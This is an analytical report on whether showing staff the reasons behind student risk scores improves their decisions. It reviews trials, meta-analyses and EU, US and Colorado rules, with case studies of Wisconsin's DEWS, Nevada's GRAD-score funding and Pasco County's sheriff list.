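There seems to be no published trial in which some school or college staff saw only students' risk scores while others also saw the reasons for them. The evaluations in Wisconsin, Montana, Florida, Guatemala and the Midwest did not make this comparison, though someone may have made it elsewhere, for instance in an online course. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, from September 2026, says it is still untested whether instructors read such explanations correctly and whether acting on them improves learning.

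The closest test was in job centers in one European country, where counselors who saw explanations judged jobseekers' risk less accurately. In controlled experiments, explanations have on average improved people's decisions slightly or not at all.

### What education studies have measured

An explanation could change what staff think of a score, what they decide, what help they give or how students do. Education researchers have studied all four, but mostly without comparing the effects of showing scores with and without explanations.

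The weakest evidence comes from asking people for their opinions. Lünich and Keller (2024) surveyed 1,047 German students to test whether a model's simplicity and accuracy affected how fair they found its predictions of academic performance. A university can use surveys like this to gauge how students might react to a system, but not what an adviser would do with it. People can also like an explanation without making better decisions.

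*AI Knows Best?* (2025) is more relevant because it studies decisions, specifically whether highlighted text and written explanations help people judge how effective tutoring feedback is. But judging a tutor's message is quite different from deciding which student needs a home visit.

Records of the help students actually received are rarer. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) uses data from Georgia State University's trial of extra advising. Students whose advisers asked them to make an appointment or warned them about slow progress tended to do worse later. The paper argues that this was because advisers had noticed problems the risk algorithm missed, not because they were harming students. Most often, advisers asked for an appointment because the student had skipped an earlier one or never scheduled one. The algorithm did not have this information, so an explanation of the risk score could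 not have included it.

These records also show why a school can't judge explanations just by comparing students who got help with students who didn't. Staff help students who are struggling, which can make good help look harmful. They also help students who ask for it, and those students may be more motivated than others.

The trials that measured student outcomes did not test explanations. In the Dutch university trial by Plak and colleagues, giving counselors students' predicted risk did not reduce dropout. The paper on that trial, *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, suggests that counselors may also need "actionable feedback" and recommended practices, but the trial did not test these. Two British universities varied how they contacted students their systems had flagged, according to TASO's *new report using learning analytics to prompt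 student support interventions*. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) evaluates AI-guided student support as a whole package and without random assignment, so it can't isolate the effect of explanations either.

New features for students are not necessarily harmless. *Show me the numbers!* (2023) describes an experiment on a website for practicing German spelling. Dropout, which here meant quitting work on the site, not leaving school, averaged 12.3% on the ordinary site and 14.1% to 15.5% on three versions with added features for students. These differences were small, and students' spelling ability did not differ significantly between versions.

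### Why indicator systems can't settle the question

Indicator systems offer an indirect comparison, because staff can always see which rule flagged a student. Their benefits have also been modest, as in the EWIMS trial, so knowing why a system flagged a student does not guarantee large gains.

The EWIMS trial doesn't show whether explanations help. Schools in the program got the flags, the reasons for them and a new team process all at once, and the trial compared them with schools that got none of these, so the reasons could account for all of the improvement or none of it. Most schools in the program also barely implemented it.

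Comparing EWIMS with DEWS doesn't show whether giving staff the reasons for a flag makes a difference, either. The EWIMS trial measured absences and course failures across whole schools, while the Wisconsin study of DEWS measured graduation among students close to a cut-off. The two systems also served different grades and used different data. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to give two groups of schools the same flags and show the reasons to only one group.

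### A score without reasons in child protection

Evidence from child protection suggests that a risk score can improve decisions even without an explanation. US child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and staff often have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was an early user of risk scores for this decision. Studies comparing decisions before and after the county introduced the scores found smaller racial gaps in the agency's interventions afterwards, but the effects on children's welfare were less clear.

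*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to review new reports. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years, but only for randomly chosen families. The workers knew what kinds of data the model used but were not told why a particular score was high or low. The model's AUC was 0.76, a little below the 0.80 for DEWS.

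When the score was available, an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children (p = 0.068).

These results are promising but not conclusive. The researchers chose the six parts of the index in advance, but not how to combine them, and none of the six showed a statistically significant change by itself. In some cases, a fault prevented the team from seeing a score that should have been available. Those children did about as well as the control group, which suggests that the score itself improved outcomes.

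The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. The investigators normally did not see the score themselves, so they were probably not just looking harder.

The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With the score available, workers wrote more often about siblings and custody and, for children with a longer history, about what was new. Because the score summarized the family's past, workers may have had more time to discuss the current report, which the model had no data on. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

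The score may also have corrected some unfair decisions. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when teams had it. However, the sample included only 170 Black children.

No group in the trial saw reasons for the score, so showing them might have improved the results further. Schools also can't assume that a bare score would work as well for them, because the Colorado teams had to decide about every family and looked at the score during meetings they were already holding. A school counselor has to open a dashboard, find time to discuss the student and then find help to offer.

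### Adding reasons to a score in job centers

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to the missing trial in schools, a trial run in a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. Counselors had to rate each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for at least a year. A model gave them a score and a rating of low, medium or high, and they could keep or change the rating.

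The researchers randomly chose three job centers, with 79 counselors, to receive explanations as well. For someone rated high-risk, these counselors saw the six factors that had raised the score most, calculated with SHAP. The 77 counselors in three other centers saw only the score and rating.

The published results cover 5,728 people whom the model rated high-risk. Counselors' final ratings were less accurate when they saw explanations:

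| Factors in the explanation | Change in accuracy compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| College education not listed | −3.5 percentage points |
| College education listed | −13.9 percentage points |

The model associated a college degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counselors tended to think graduates were at lower risk. Wan and colleagues argue that an explanation listing "college education" drew counselors' attention to this difference and away from other relevant facts. Most of the extra loss of accuracy came from cases where counselors overrode the model.

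Something similar could easily happen in a school. Suppose an odd pattern in old data had led DEWS to list "no suspensions" among the reasons for a high-risk label. A counselor might have dismissed the label as absurd, even if the student's absences and test scores justified it.

People may want explanations most in these situations. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes a project on explaining risk scores to child-welfare specialists, who were less interested in how the model worked than in why its prediction differed from their own. In the job centers, counselors learned which factors the model had used, but not why a degree would raise someone's risk. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) drew on a field study of a multinational fashion company to warn, in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead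 to Lower Decision-making Performance*, that interpretable models can make decisions worse.

The job center result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers assigned whole centers and had only six. There are only 20 ways to choose three centers out of six, so even if all three centers with explanations had done worse than all three without, a split that extreme in either direction would happen by chance one time in ten. The researchers seem to have calculated the published margins of error as if each jobseeker were a separate test. The gap between the two rows of the table is more reliable than either figure alone, since a center with generally weaker counselors would do worse in both rows.

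Accuracy is also hard to interpret when staff can change the outcome. If a counselor correctly rates someone high-risk and then helps that person find work quickly, the rating counts as wrong. Better help could therefore have lowered the measured accuracy in the centers with explanations. But it would not explain why accuracy fell most when counselors overrode the tool's high-risk rating, because successful help would have made those overrides count as correct.

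### What controlled experiments show

Many more studies have tested explanations in experiments, where participants make decisions with help from an AI system and researchers know the right answers. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of earlier studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Explanations did not solve this problem. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, and the combinations did better on creative tasks than on decisions.

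This is a demanding standard. Suppose a counselor working alone identifies 60% of future dropouts, the model alone identifies 75%, and the counselor using the model identifies 70%. The combination fails the standard because it does worse than the model alone, even though the model has helped the counselor a lot.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, measured the effect of explanations more directly, by comparing people who got AI predictions with explanations and people who got AI predictions alone. This part of the analysis covered 7,706 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations:

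| Studies | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

Adding explanations to predictions improved accuracy by less than 1 percentage point overall, if one standard deviation of accuracy is 10 points. In the most reliable studies, the effect was about half as large and could be due to chance. Predictions and explanations together improved decisions by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI support, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions. Counterfactual explanations did no better than other kinds.

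An average this small can result from large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that one important difference between settings is whether people find out if they were right. They re-examined the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case.

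When people received explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval for that estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

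If feedback matters this much, schools have a problem, because their counselors wait years to learn how a student turned out. The job center counselors never learned whether their ratings were accurate. A school could avoid the delay by having staff practice on the records of former students. They would see a student's score and the reasons for it, decide how much to trust the score, and then learn what happened to the student.

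### When reasons make a wrong score convincing

Over-reliance means accepting a prediction that one should have rejected. Explanations can cause it because a score that comes with reasons seems better justified, even when it is wrong.

Suppose a counselor reviews 100 risk labels, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The numbers are invented:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels the counselor accepts | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
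| Wrong labels the counselor accepts | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Correct decisions in total | 68 | 68 |

The counselor accepts 12 more labels because of the reasons given, but half of those labels are wrong, so the counselor makes as many mistakes as before. A survey would probably find that the counselor trusts the system more. In a system like DEWS, where about 70% of high-risk labels were false alarms, if counselors trusted the labels more in general, most of the additional high-risk labels they accepted would be for students who were going to graduate anyway.

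*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Their average accuracy did not improve. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, which matters to a counselor with dozens of students to review.

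Written reasons don't always have this effect. In a November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people given written reasons correctly followed or overrode the AI's advice more often, by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points depending on how the system presented the advice. They were not measurably less willing to override bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* also cites earlier research in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong, but other research in which people with less expertise were more likely to over-rely on AI. This is a concern for schools, where staff may know their students well but have little training in what the scores mean.

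Language models add another risk, because the reasons they write can be wrong. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger analysis of how much students benefit from advanced math courses. For one student, the small model predicted a benefit of 0.33, well above the average of 0.23, but the larger analysis had estimated about 0.22, slightly below average.

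The small model's main reason was the student's combination of strong math results and a poor school climate. In the larger analysis, this combination had reduced the benefit, and its effect was much smaller. The small model then recommended enrolling the student. This was an unusually large error for that model, but a counselor could not have known that from reading the paragraph.

The job centers show that explanations can also make people reject good predictions. In both cases, staff judge the prediction by whether the reasons given for it sound right. Training staff only to trust the scores more, or only to question them more, would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

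### How explanations could help

The best argument for explanations is that they could help staff choose the right support for each student. From a risk score alone, a counselor can see that two students are equally likely to miss graduation, but not that one is behind in math and the other is often absent. *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (2025), which uses data from Brazil's national school assessment, makes this argument for SHAP. It suggests that principals could group struggling students by the main factors behind their predictions, then offer some of them more experienced teachers and others after-school programs that involve their families. It does not test whether this works.

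Explanations could help more students graduate by helping staff choose the right program for each one. Suppose 20 students have the same risk score, but ten need tutoring and ten need attendance support, and the school has ten places in each program. The right program raises a student's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points, and the wrong one raises it by 2. If staff assign places at random, about half of the students get the right program, and the school gains an average of 1.2 graduates. If explanations let staff match every student correctly, the school gains an average of 2.

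Explanations would add this much only if they led staff to the right program and staff could not have identified it themselves. Most counselors can look up a student's absences and grades in a minute or two. And a factor that raises a student's risk score may not be the cause of the student's difficulties.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzed two earlier experiments and found support for the idea that explanations help when they give people new information. In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text expressed positive or negative feelings, and explanations barely helped because they added little to what readers could already see.

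By this logic, "25 absences" is a poor explanation for a counselor who has been calling the student's parents all year, but it could be valuable to a high school counselor who has never met an incoming ninth grader. Explanations might therefore be most useful in the summer before high school, when Wisconsin's counselors used DEWS most.

### A trial that would test this

A state or software company could test the argument by randomly dividing schools that already use the same risk model into three groups:

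- **Score only.** Staff see each student's score and risk label.
- **Score with reasons.** Staff also see the main factors that raised or lowered the score.
- **Reasons with a recommended action.** Staff see the score, the factors and a suggested next step, such as a call home or a place in a tutoring program.

The third version resembles products already on sale. Unifyed's *STUDENTX RETENTION* page advertises a screen where a college adviser sees a student's risk score, the factors behind it and next steps recommended by AI. For a fair test, the recommendations should be limited to programs that the school offers and that have worked for similar students. Otherwise, a poor result might only mean that the software recommended the wrong help.

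A fourth group with no scores would be useful if enough schools agreed, because a score without an explanation might do harm. One researcher interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2022) worried that a teacher who saw a poor prediction might give up on that student and spend the time on others. If that happened, adding explanations could look helpful only because it undid some of the harm.

The trial would need records of which students staff helped, what help they gave and why, as well as the students' attendance, course results and eventual graduation. The combination would be informative:

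| Compared with score only, staff who see reasons | Students' results | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same help | Same | Staff did not use the reasons or already knew them |
| Give different help | Same | The new choices were no better than the old ones |
| Give different help | Better | The reasons improved the match between students and help |
| Give different help | Worse | The reasons misled staff |

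If the schools with recommendations were the only ones that improved, the useful part was probably the advice about what to do. That would fit the Guatemalan trial, where training and a manual seem to have produced most of the benefit.

Six sites, as in the job center experiment, would be far too few. Suppose half of flagged students normally fail a course, and researchers want to reliably detect a drop to 45%. With 50 flagged students per school and typical similarity between students in the same school (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), they would need about 110 schools per group, or 330 for the three main groups, compared with 73 in the EWIMS trial. Detecting a change in graduation would probably take even more schools, because the effect is likely to be smaller.

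Randomly assigning students within each school would reduce the number of schools needed to fewer than 100. But a counselor who learns from one student's explanation that changes of school count heavily in the model may then read another student's score differently, even when it comes without an explanation. That would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. The Colorado teams handled families with and without scores on the same days, and Grimon and Mills found no clear sign of spillover, though they could not rule it out. Explanations are more likely to spill over than scores because staff learn from them how the model works.

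Either design would be fairly cheap for a state that already runs an early warning system. The software can show different screens to different users, so most of the extra cost would come from recording what help students received.

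## What do current rules require of risk prediction in schools?

The main laws that could apply to risk predictions in schools mostly require someone to disclose or explain the predictions, and none requires evidence that they help students. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, but these don't start until December 2027 and probably don't cover a tool that only shows staff which students may drop out. No US federal law sets accuracy standards for early warning systems. Colorado's new law on automated decisions is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but it exempts most routine student support.

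### Is dropout prediction high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, reserves many of its duties for uses that it lists as high-risk. Media and Learning (2026) reproduces the four in education:

- admitting students to institutions or assigning them to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a student should receive or can enter
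- detecting cheating during tests

Dropout prediction is not on the list. The closest match is evaluating learning outcomes, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this use narrowly, as covering systems that contribute to a final grade or another final decision about a student's path. They exclude "learning analytics platforms that track student engagement and progress" and pass insights to teachers. DEWS fits that description fairly well, since the state meant its labels to help counselors decide which students to check on.

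A model used for a different purpose could be classified differently. The draft guidelines treat assigning students to particular courses or programs as high-risk, along with recommending placements and levels of support for students with special educational needs. If a district bought a dropout model to decide who moves to an alternative program, the model would probably be high-risk. The draft's discussion of high-risk uses also includes a system that recommends extra reading support for a student with dyslexia. A model that recommends tutoring for a student who may fail math is harder to classify because it resembles both that system and the exempt analytics platform.

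The classification depends on the developer's intended purpose, but schools may use a system for something else. Racine's middle schools, for example, used DEWS labels to choose students for a program with a separate classroom. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a school that repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk can become its legal "provider" and take on the developer's duties.

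A use on the Act's high-risk list stays there even if a counselor makes the final decision, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. A dropout model also can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks such as sorting files. According to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, that exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a risk score is a form of profiling. But profiling doesn't make a system high-risk if its use is not on the list.

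All of this could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so an indicator system probably falls outside the Act, whatever schools use it for. Its fixed cut-offs can still produce as many false alarms as a trained model.

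### What the high-risk duties would require, and when

If a European dropout model counted as high-risk, its developer would have to test its accuracy, state that accuracy in the instructions and check the training data for bias. Under the Act's text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, schools would have to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". They would also have to tell students about the system if it helped staff make decisions about those students. None of the Wisconsin students Feathers interviewed had known that DEWS existed.

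Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, public bodies and private providers of public services would have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It does not have to include evidence that the system achieves its purpose.

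The European Commission's *Article 86* would also give students a right to an explanation. A student could ask the school what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A student might qualify if the school moved them to a separate classroom because of a risk label, but probably not if a counselor saw the label and called home. The school could answer that it relied on the label and the student's absences, without saying how often such labels are wrong.

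These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date for the listed uses is December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the other duties and the amended dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not postpone it. But it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, so it is doubtful that a student could use it before December 2027.

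Two other provisions matter even if dropout prediction is not high-risk:

- **Staff training.** Since February 2025, organizations that develop or use any AI system have had to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. The July 2026 amendments weakened this, and they now have to "take measures to support" that understanding.
- **Data for bias checks.** The amendments let developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. A European education ministry could therefore compare a dropout model's errors by ethnic group. If the model is not high-risk, this provision permits the check but does not require it.

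### What US federal law covers

The federal policy that comes closest to requiring evidence of benefit covers only AI that federal agencies use themselves, so state education agencies and school districts don't have to follow it. In that policy, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, train the people who operate it, and write an impact assessment that includes the expected benefit. The Education Department's July 2025 guidance allows schools to spend federal grants on AI if they comply with existing law, but it does not set a standard of accuracy.

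Civil rights law offers families little help when a system's predictions are wrong more often for one racial group than another. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race discrimination in programs that receive federal money. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI.

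Families can still sue over intentional discrimination. They might have had such a case over DEWS, because it used race as an input. But the court would have asked whether the state had a strong enough reason to use race, not how often the labels were wrong.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) lets parents see their child's school records and ask for corrections. A risk score that a school keeps on file is probably such a record, so a Wisconsin parent could have asked to see it, but only if they knew it existed. Asking for a correction is more useful for a wrong absence count than for a prediction, because FERPA generally doesn't let parents challenge a school's judgments, such as a correctly recorded grade.

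### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It covers technology that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings or predictions, if they "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about access to an education opportunity. The technology doesn't have to use machine learning, so the law could also cover some indicator systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the company xAI could delay the start date.

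The law excludes "routine academic administration and student support processes" that do not materially influence such a decision. Using a risk score to decide which students a counselor talks to first is therefore probably exempt. The extent to which the law covers public schools is also unclear. It applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a school district, but its special provisions for schools suggest that legislators expected it to cover at least some.

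The law does not define "education opportunity". If the term covers a place in a tutoring program, and a school fills the places by risk score, the law gives rights only to the students who don't get one. In the Wisconsin example of 1,000 eighth graders, those could include the 25 students labeled low risk who would not graduate on time. But these students would have little reason to complain about not getting tutoring if they didn't know they needed it.

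Where the law does apply, the school must give notice that it uses the technology. If a decision goes against a student, the school has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's role in it. The student can then ask the school to correct wrong data, but not the prediction or score itself. The student can also ask for a review by a trained person who knows the main factors behind the score and does not simply defer to it. Schools can handle these steps through their existing FERPA procedures.

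Developers must tell schools what the system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and what limitations they know about. They do not have to measure its accuracy, its errors by group or its effect on students. The new law drops two requirements that the 2024 law would have imposed: impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Existing discrimination law still applies.

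Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, and violators usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. For 2026–27, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position.

### Would these duties have exposed Wisconsin's problems?

The table assumes that each duty had applied to DEWS, which is generous to the high-risk duties and to Colorado's law.

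| Duty | Unequal errors | Untrained staff | No measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: developer tests accuracy and checks for bias (high-risk only) | Probably | No | No |
| EU: school assigns trained people to oversight (high-risk only) | No | Yes | No |
| EU: public body assesses impact on rights (high-risk only) | Possibly | Partly | No |
| EU: school explains a decision (high-risk only) | No | No | No |
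| EU: staff training in AI (all AI systems) | No | Partly | No |
| Colorado: developer discloses known limitations | Only if already known | No | No |
| Colorado: notice, correction and human review | No | Only for reviewers | No |
| FERPA: access to records | No | No | No |

Even the EU's bias checks might not have shown clearly how DEWS's errors differed by race, because the Act does not say which measure of bias to use. Depending on the measure, a developer could have concluded that DEWS was too pessimistic about Black students or about White students.

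In 2021, Wisconsin's education agency found large racial gaps in its false alarm rates. Colorado's disclosure duty would have required the agency to tell districts about them. Cudahy's superintendent instead seems to have learned of the errors from The Markup two years later. But the agency had chosen to do that analysis. A developer that never compares its errors by race has no known gap to disclose, so a duty like this can discourage testing.

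Explanations would not have revealed the gaps either, because each one covers a single student. A counselor could read dozens of reasonable explanations without noticing that the system wrongly flagged one group more often.

The EU's oversight duty most directly addresses the lack of training in Wisconsin's districts. It would make each district responsible for having trained people, but it doesn't fund the training. The weaker duty that covers all AI systems might have changed little, since Wisconsin already offered training sessions and an action guide. Colorado requires a trained person to look at the case only after a decision has gone against a student and the student has asked for a review.

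None of the duties would have shown whether DEWS helped students graduate. A developer can meet an accuracy requirement using old records alone, and a school can explain every decision correctly while offering help that doesn't work. The EU's impact assessment covers the harm a system might do, so a harmless but ineffective system could pass it.

### Why the rules favor disclosure

The European Commission argues on its *AI Act* web page that people often can't find out why an AI system made a prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The European consumer organization BEUC campaigned for the right to an explanation on similar grounds. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people can't challenge a decision they don't understand, which lets companies escape scrutiny.

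This reasoning works best when a system denies people something they want, such as a loan or a job, because they know they were refused and have a reason to object. Early warning systems mostly decide who gets extra help, and a student the system misses may never find out. Rights that depend on complaints are therefore a weak check on these systems.

Regulators also limited or delayed stricter duties for practical reasons. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because complying with them had become more burdensome than it expected. Developers were supposed to have official technical standards to follow, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they had published only one standard by October 2026. The EU also softened the staff training duty, partly because of the burden on small companies.

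Many in the technology industry warned that Colorado's 2024 law would drive companies out of the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. State senator James Coleman, a sponsor of the replacement, said it protects consumers and is "reasonable for businesses to comply with". EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement exempts many organizations likely to make such decisions and doesn't let people sue.

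Cost is a weaker objection to testing a state's own early warning system for accuracy and unequal errors than to demanding proof of benefit. The state already has the scores and graduation records needed for testing, and Wisconsin's agency did its racial analysis without any law requiring it. But even with statewide records, Perdomo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the high-risk label raised graduation rates, so a small district could hardly prove it alone.

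## What should public bodies show before and after they deploy risk predictions?

Before launching a risk prediction system, a public body should show that the system finds people a simple rule would miss and that staff have help to offer them. Afterwards, it should show that staff acted on the flags and that people were better off as a result. In Wisconsin, most of these checks would have cost far less than the help, and the state already had many of the records it needed.

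### How Wisconsin's system came to an end

Wisconsin launched DEWS in 2012, a year after its education agency asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts and did not get it. In 2021 the agency's own analysis found large racial gaps in the system's false alarms. The Markup reported in April 2023 that the agency had not told the schools using DEWS about this finding. In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the agency defended the system, saying it uses the past to predict the future in order "to change course in the present".

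The criticism continued that September, when The Markup argued that preventing dropout sounds like a strong enough reason for a government to use race, but "not if it didn't work." The research had not shown that DEWS was ineffective, but no study had shown that it worked.

On October 12, 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction took the scores offline, along with those of a second system that predicted college and career readiness. In its notice to districts, the department called this a pause while it explored tools that met schools' current needs. It did not mention race, false alarms or the research in the notice, so other states could not tell from it whether Wisconsin thought the system had failed. In August 2026, the department was still telling schools on its website that it was "evaluating the future of these early warning systems". It named no replacement and advised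 schools to use their local data.

### Nevada turns a warning score into a budget

Districts in several states use Infinite Campus's GRAD score to find individual students who need attention (Education Week, 2024), while Nevada uses it to divide money between districts. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state's Commission on School Funding, says Nevada was the first state to put a machine-learning prediction into its school funding formula. Most other states rely on family poverty, according to the Commission's comparison of state formulas (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2025).

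The score runs from 50 to 150, and a low score means a low chance of graduating. Each October 1, students in the lowest fifth statewide count as at risk. The Nevada Independent reported a cut-off of 72. In fiscal year 2025, each of these students brought in an extra $3,294, or 35% of the base amount, unless the student already qualified for special education or English learner funding.

This concentrated the money on far fewer students. According to Nevada Department of Education figures, the state previously spread about $67 million over 272,000 at-risk students, about $250 each. In 2023–24 it spent $198 million on 63,000 students, about $3,100 each. There is a good argument for this, since $250 buys very little tutoring, but a wrong score now costs a school thousands of dollars.

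The scores also change a lot from year to year. Of the students who qualified in 2022–23, 47% no longer did a year later. Some had left the public schools or moved into another funding category, but 27% no longer scored in the lowest fifth. For comparison, Tanner and colleagues found that 28% would have lost eligibility under direct certification, which identifies children whose families receive certain public benefits. That figure includes 12% whose certification changed.

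Statewide, nearly as many students joined the at-risk group as left it, so the total fell by less than 4%, but the numbers were less stable in individual districts. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the number of students counted as at-risk fell 36%, and at-risk funding fell from $15.4 million to $10.4 million. A district can't easily hire a counselor with money that may disappear the next year.

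*Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, a May 2026 article by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, argues that the formula penalizes schools for success, because a school that uses the money to get a student back on track loses that money when the student's score rises. This probably happens in some cases, but the figures don't show how many of the students who lost eligibility had improved because of extra help.

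The group wants Nevada to use direct certification instead and estimates that 90,000 to 100,000 students would qualify. The percentages in the Tanner report imply about 150,000. For 150,000 students, the current $200 million would provide about $1,300 each, so the state would have to give each student less or find more money.

Settling this argument requires knowing how well each measure identifies students who won't graduate, which Tanner and colleagues did not test. They write that the score is more precise than broad categories, "assuming" the algorithm is accurate. Nevada also applies the score to elementary pupils, although the accuracy test published by Infinite Campus's researchers covered only grades 6 to 12. Outsiders can't easily check the score because the company keeps the formula secret, which a state lawmaker has challenged, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions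 why state is using secret algorithm*.

In 2023–24, 46% of Black students counted as at risk, compared with 23% of Hispanic students and 9% of White students. Here a higher rate brings more money to the schools that Black students attend, so it may help them. But if the score makes the same kind of error as DEWS and underestimates some groups' risk, their schools will get too little money.

Nevada is reconsidering the formula. A 2025 law required the commission to review the definition of "at risk" and how well it works (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2025). That October, a subcommittee asked state officials to model simpler definitions, such as counting directly certified students who are not proficient on state tests, and one member also asked them to publish the data (Nevada State Board of Education, *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting*, 2025).

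In April 2026, a working group of the Nevada Commission on School Funding was still waiting for data on the effect of the money (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). By then, the state had allocated nearly $400 million by GRAD score in 2023–24 and 2024–25 alone. The Nevada Department of Education (2026) planned to release a study in July on test scores, absence and graduation. In May, the commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed removing the one-fifth limit as one of four possible topics for the single bill that the commission may propose.

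### School records on a sheriff's list

The Tampa Bay Times reported that schools in Pasco County, Florida, gave the county sheriff access to their early warning system, which tracked every student's grades, attendance and behavior. Yusuf Canbolat studied whether absence flags improved attendance in the same district. The district paid the sheriff $2.3 million a year to place 32 deputies in middle and high schools. The sheriff's intelligence manual said that most police departments have no way of knowing which children have "low intelligence" or come from "broken homes", but that "fortunately, these records are available to us."

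The newspaper reported in November 2020 that the office used school and child welfare records to list students who might become criminals. The list had 420 names that year, according to the Associated Press (2021), and a student could be on it because of a D or F, or because of childhood abuse. Yet the agreement between the schools and the sheriff described the deputies' task as a school would describe an ordinary early warning system: identifying students "in need of services" (Student Privacy Compass, *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program*).

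Sheriff Chris Nocco denied that his office had ever relied on grades, attendance or discipline to decide that a child was a future criminal. In May 2021 the office revised its agreement with the school board. Nocco said this was to ease parents' anxiety. The federal education department also investigated the data sharing, according to Student Privacy Compass' *U.S. Department of Education Opens an Investigation*.

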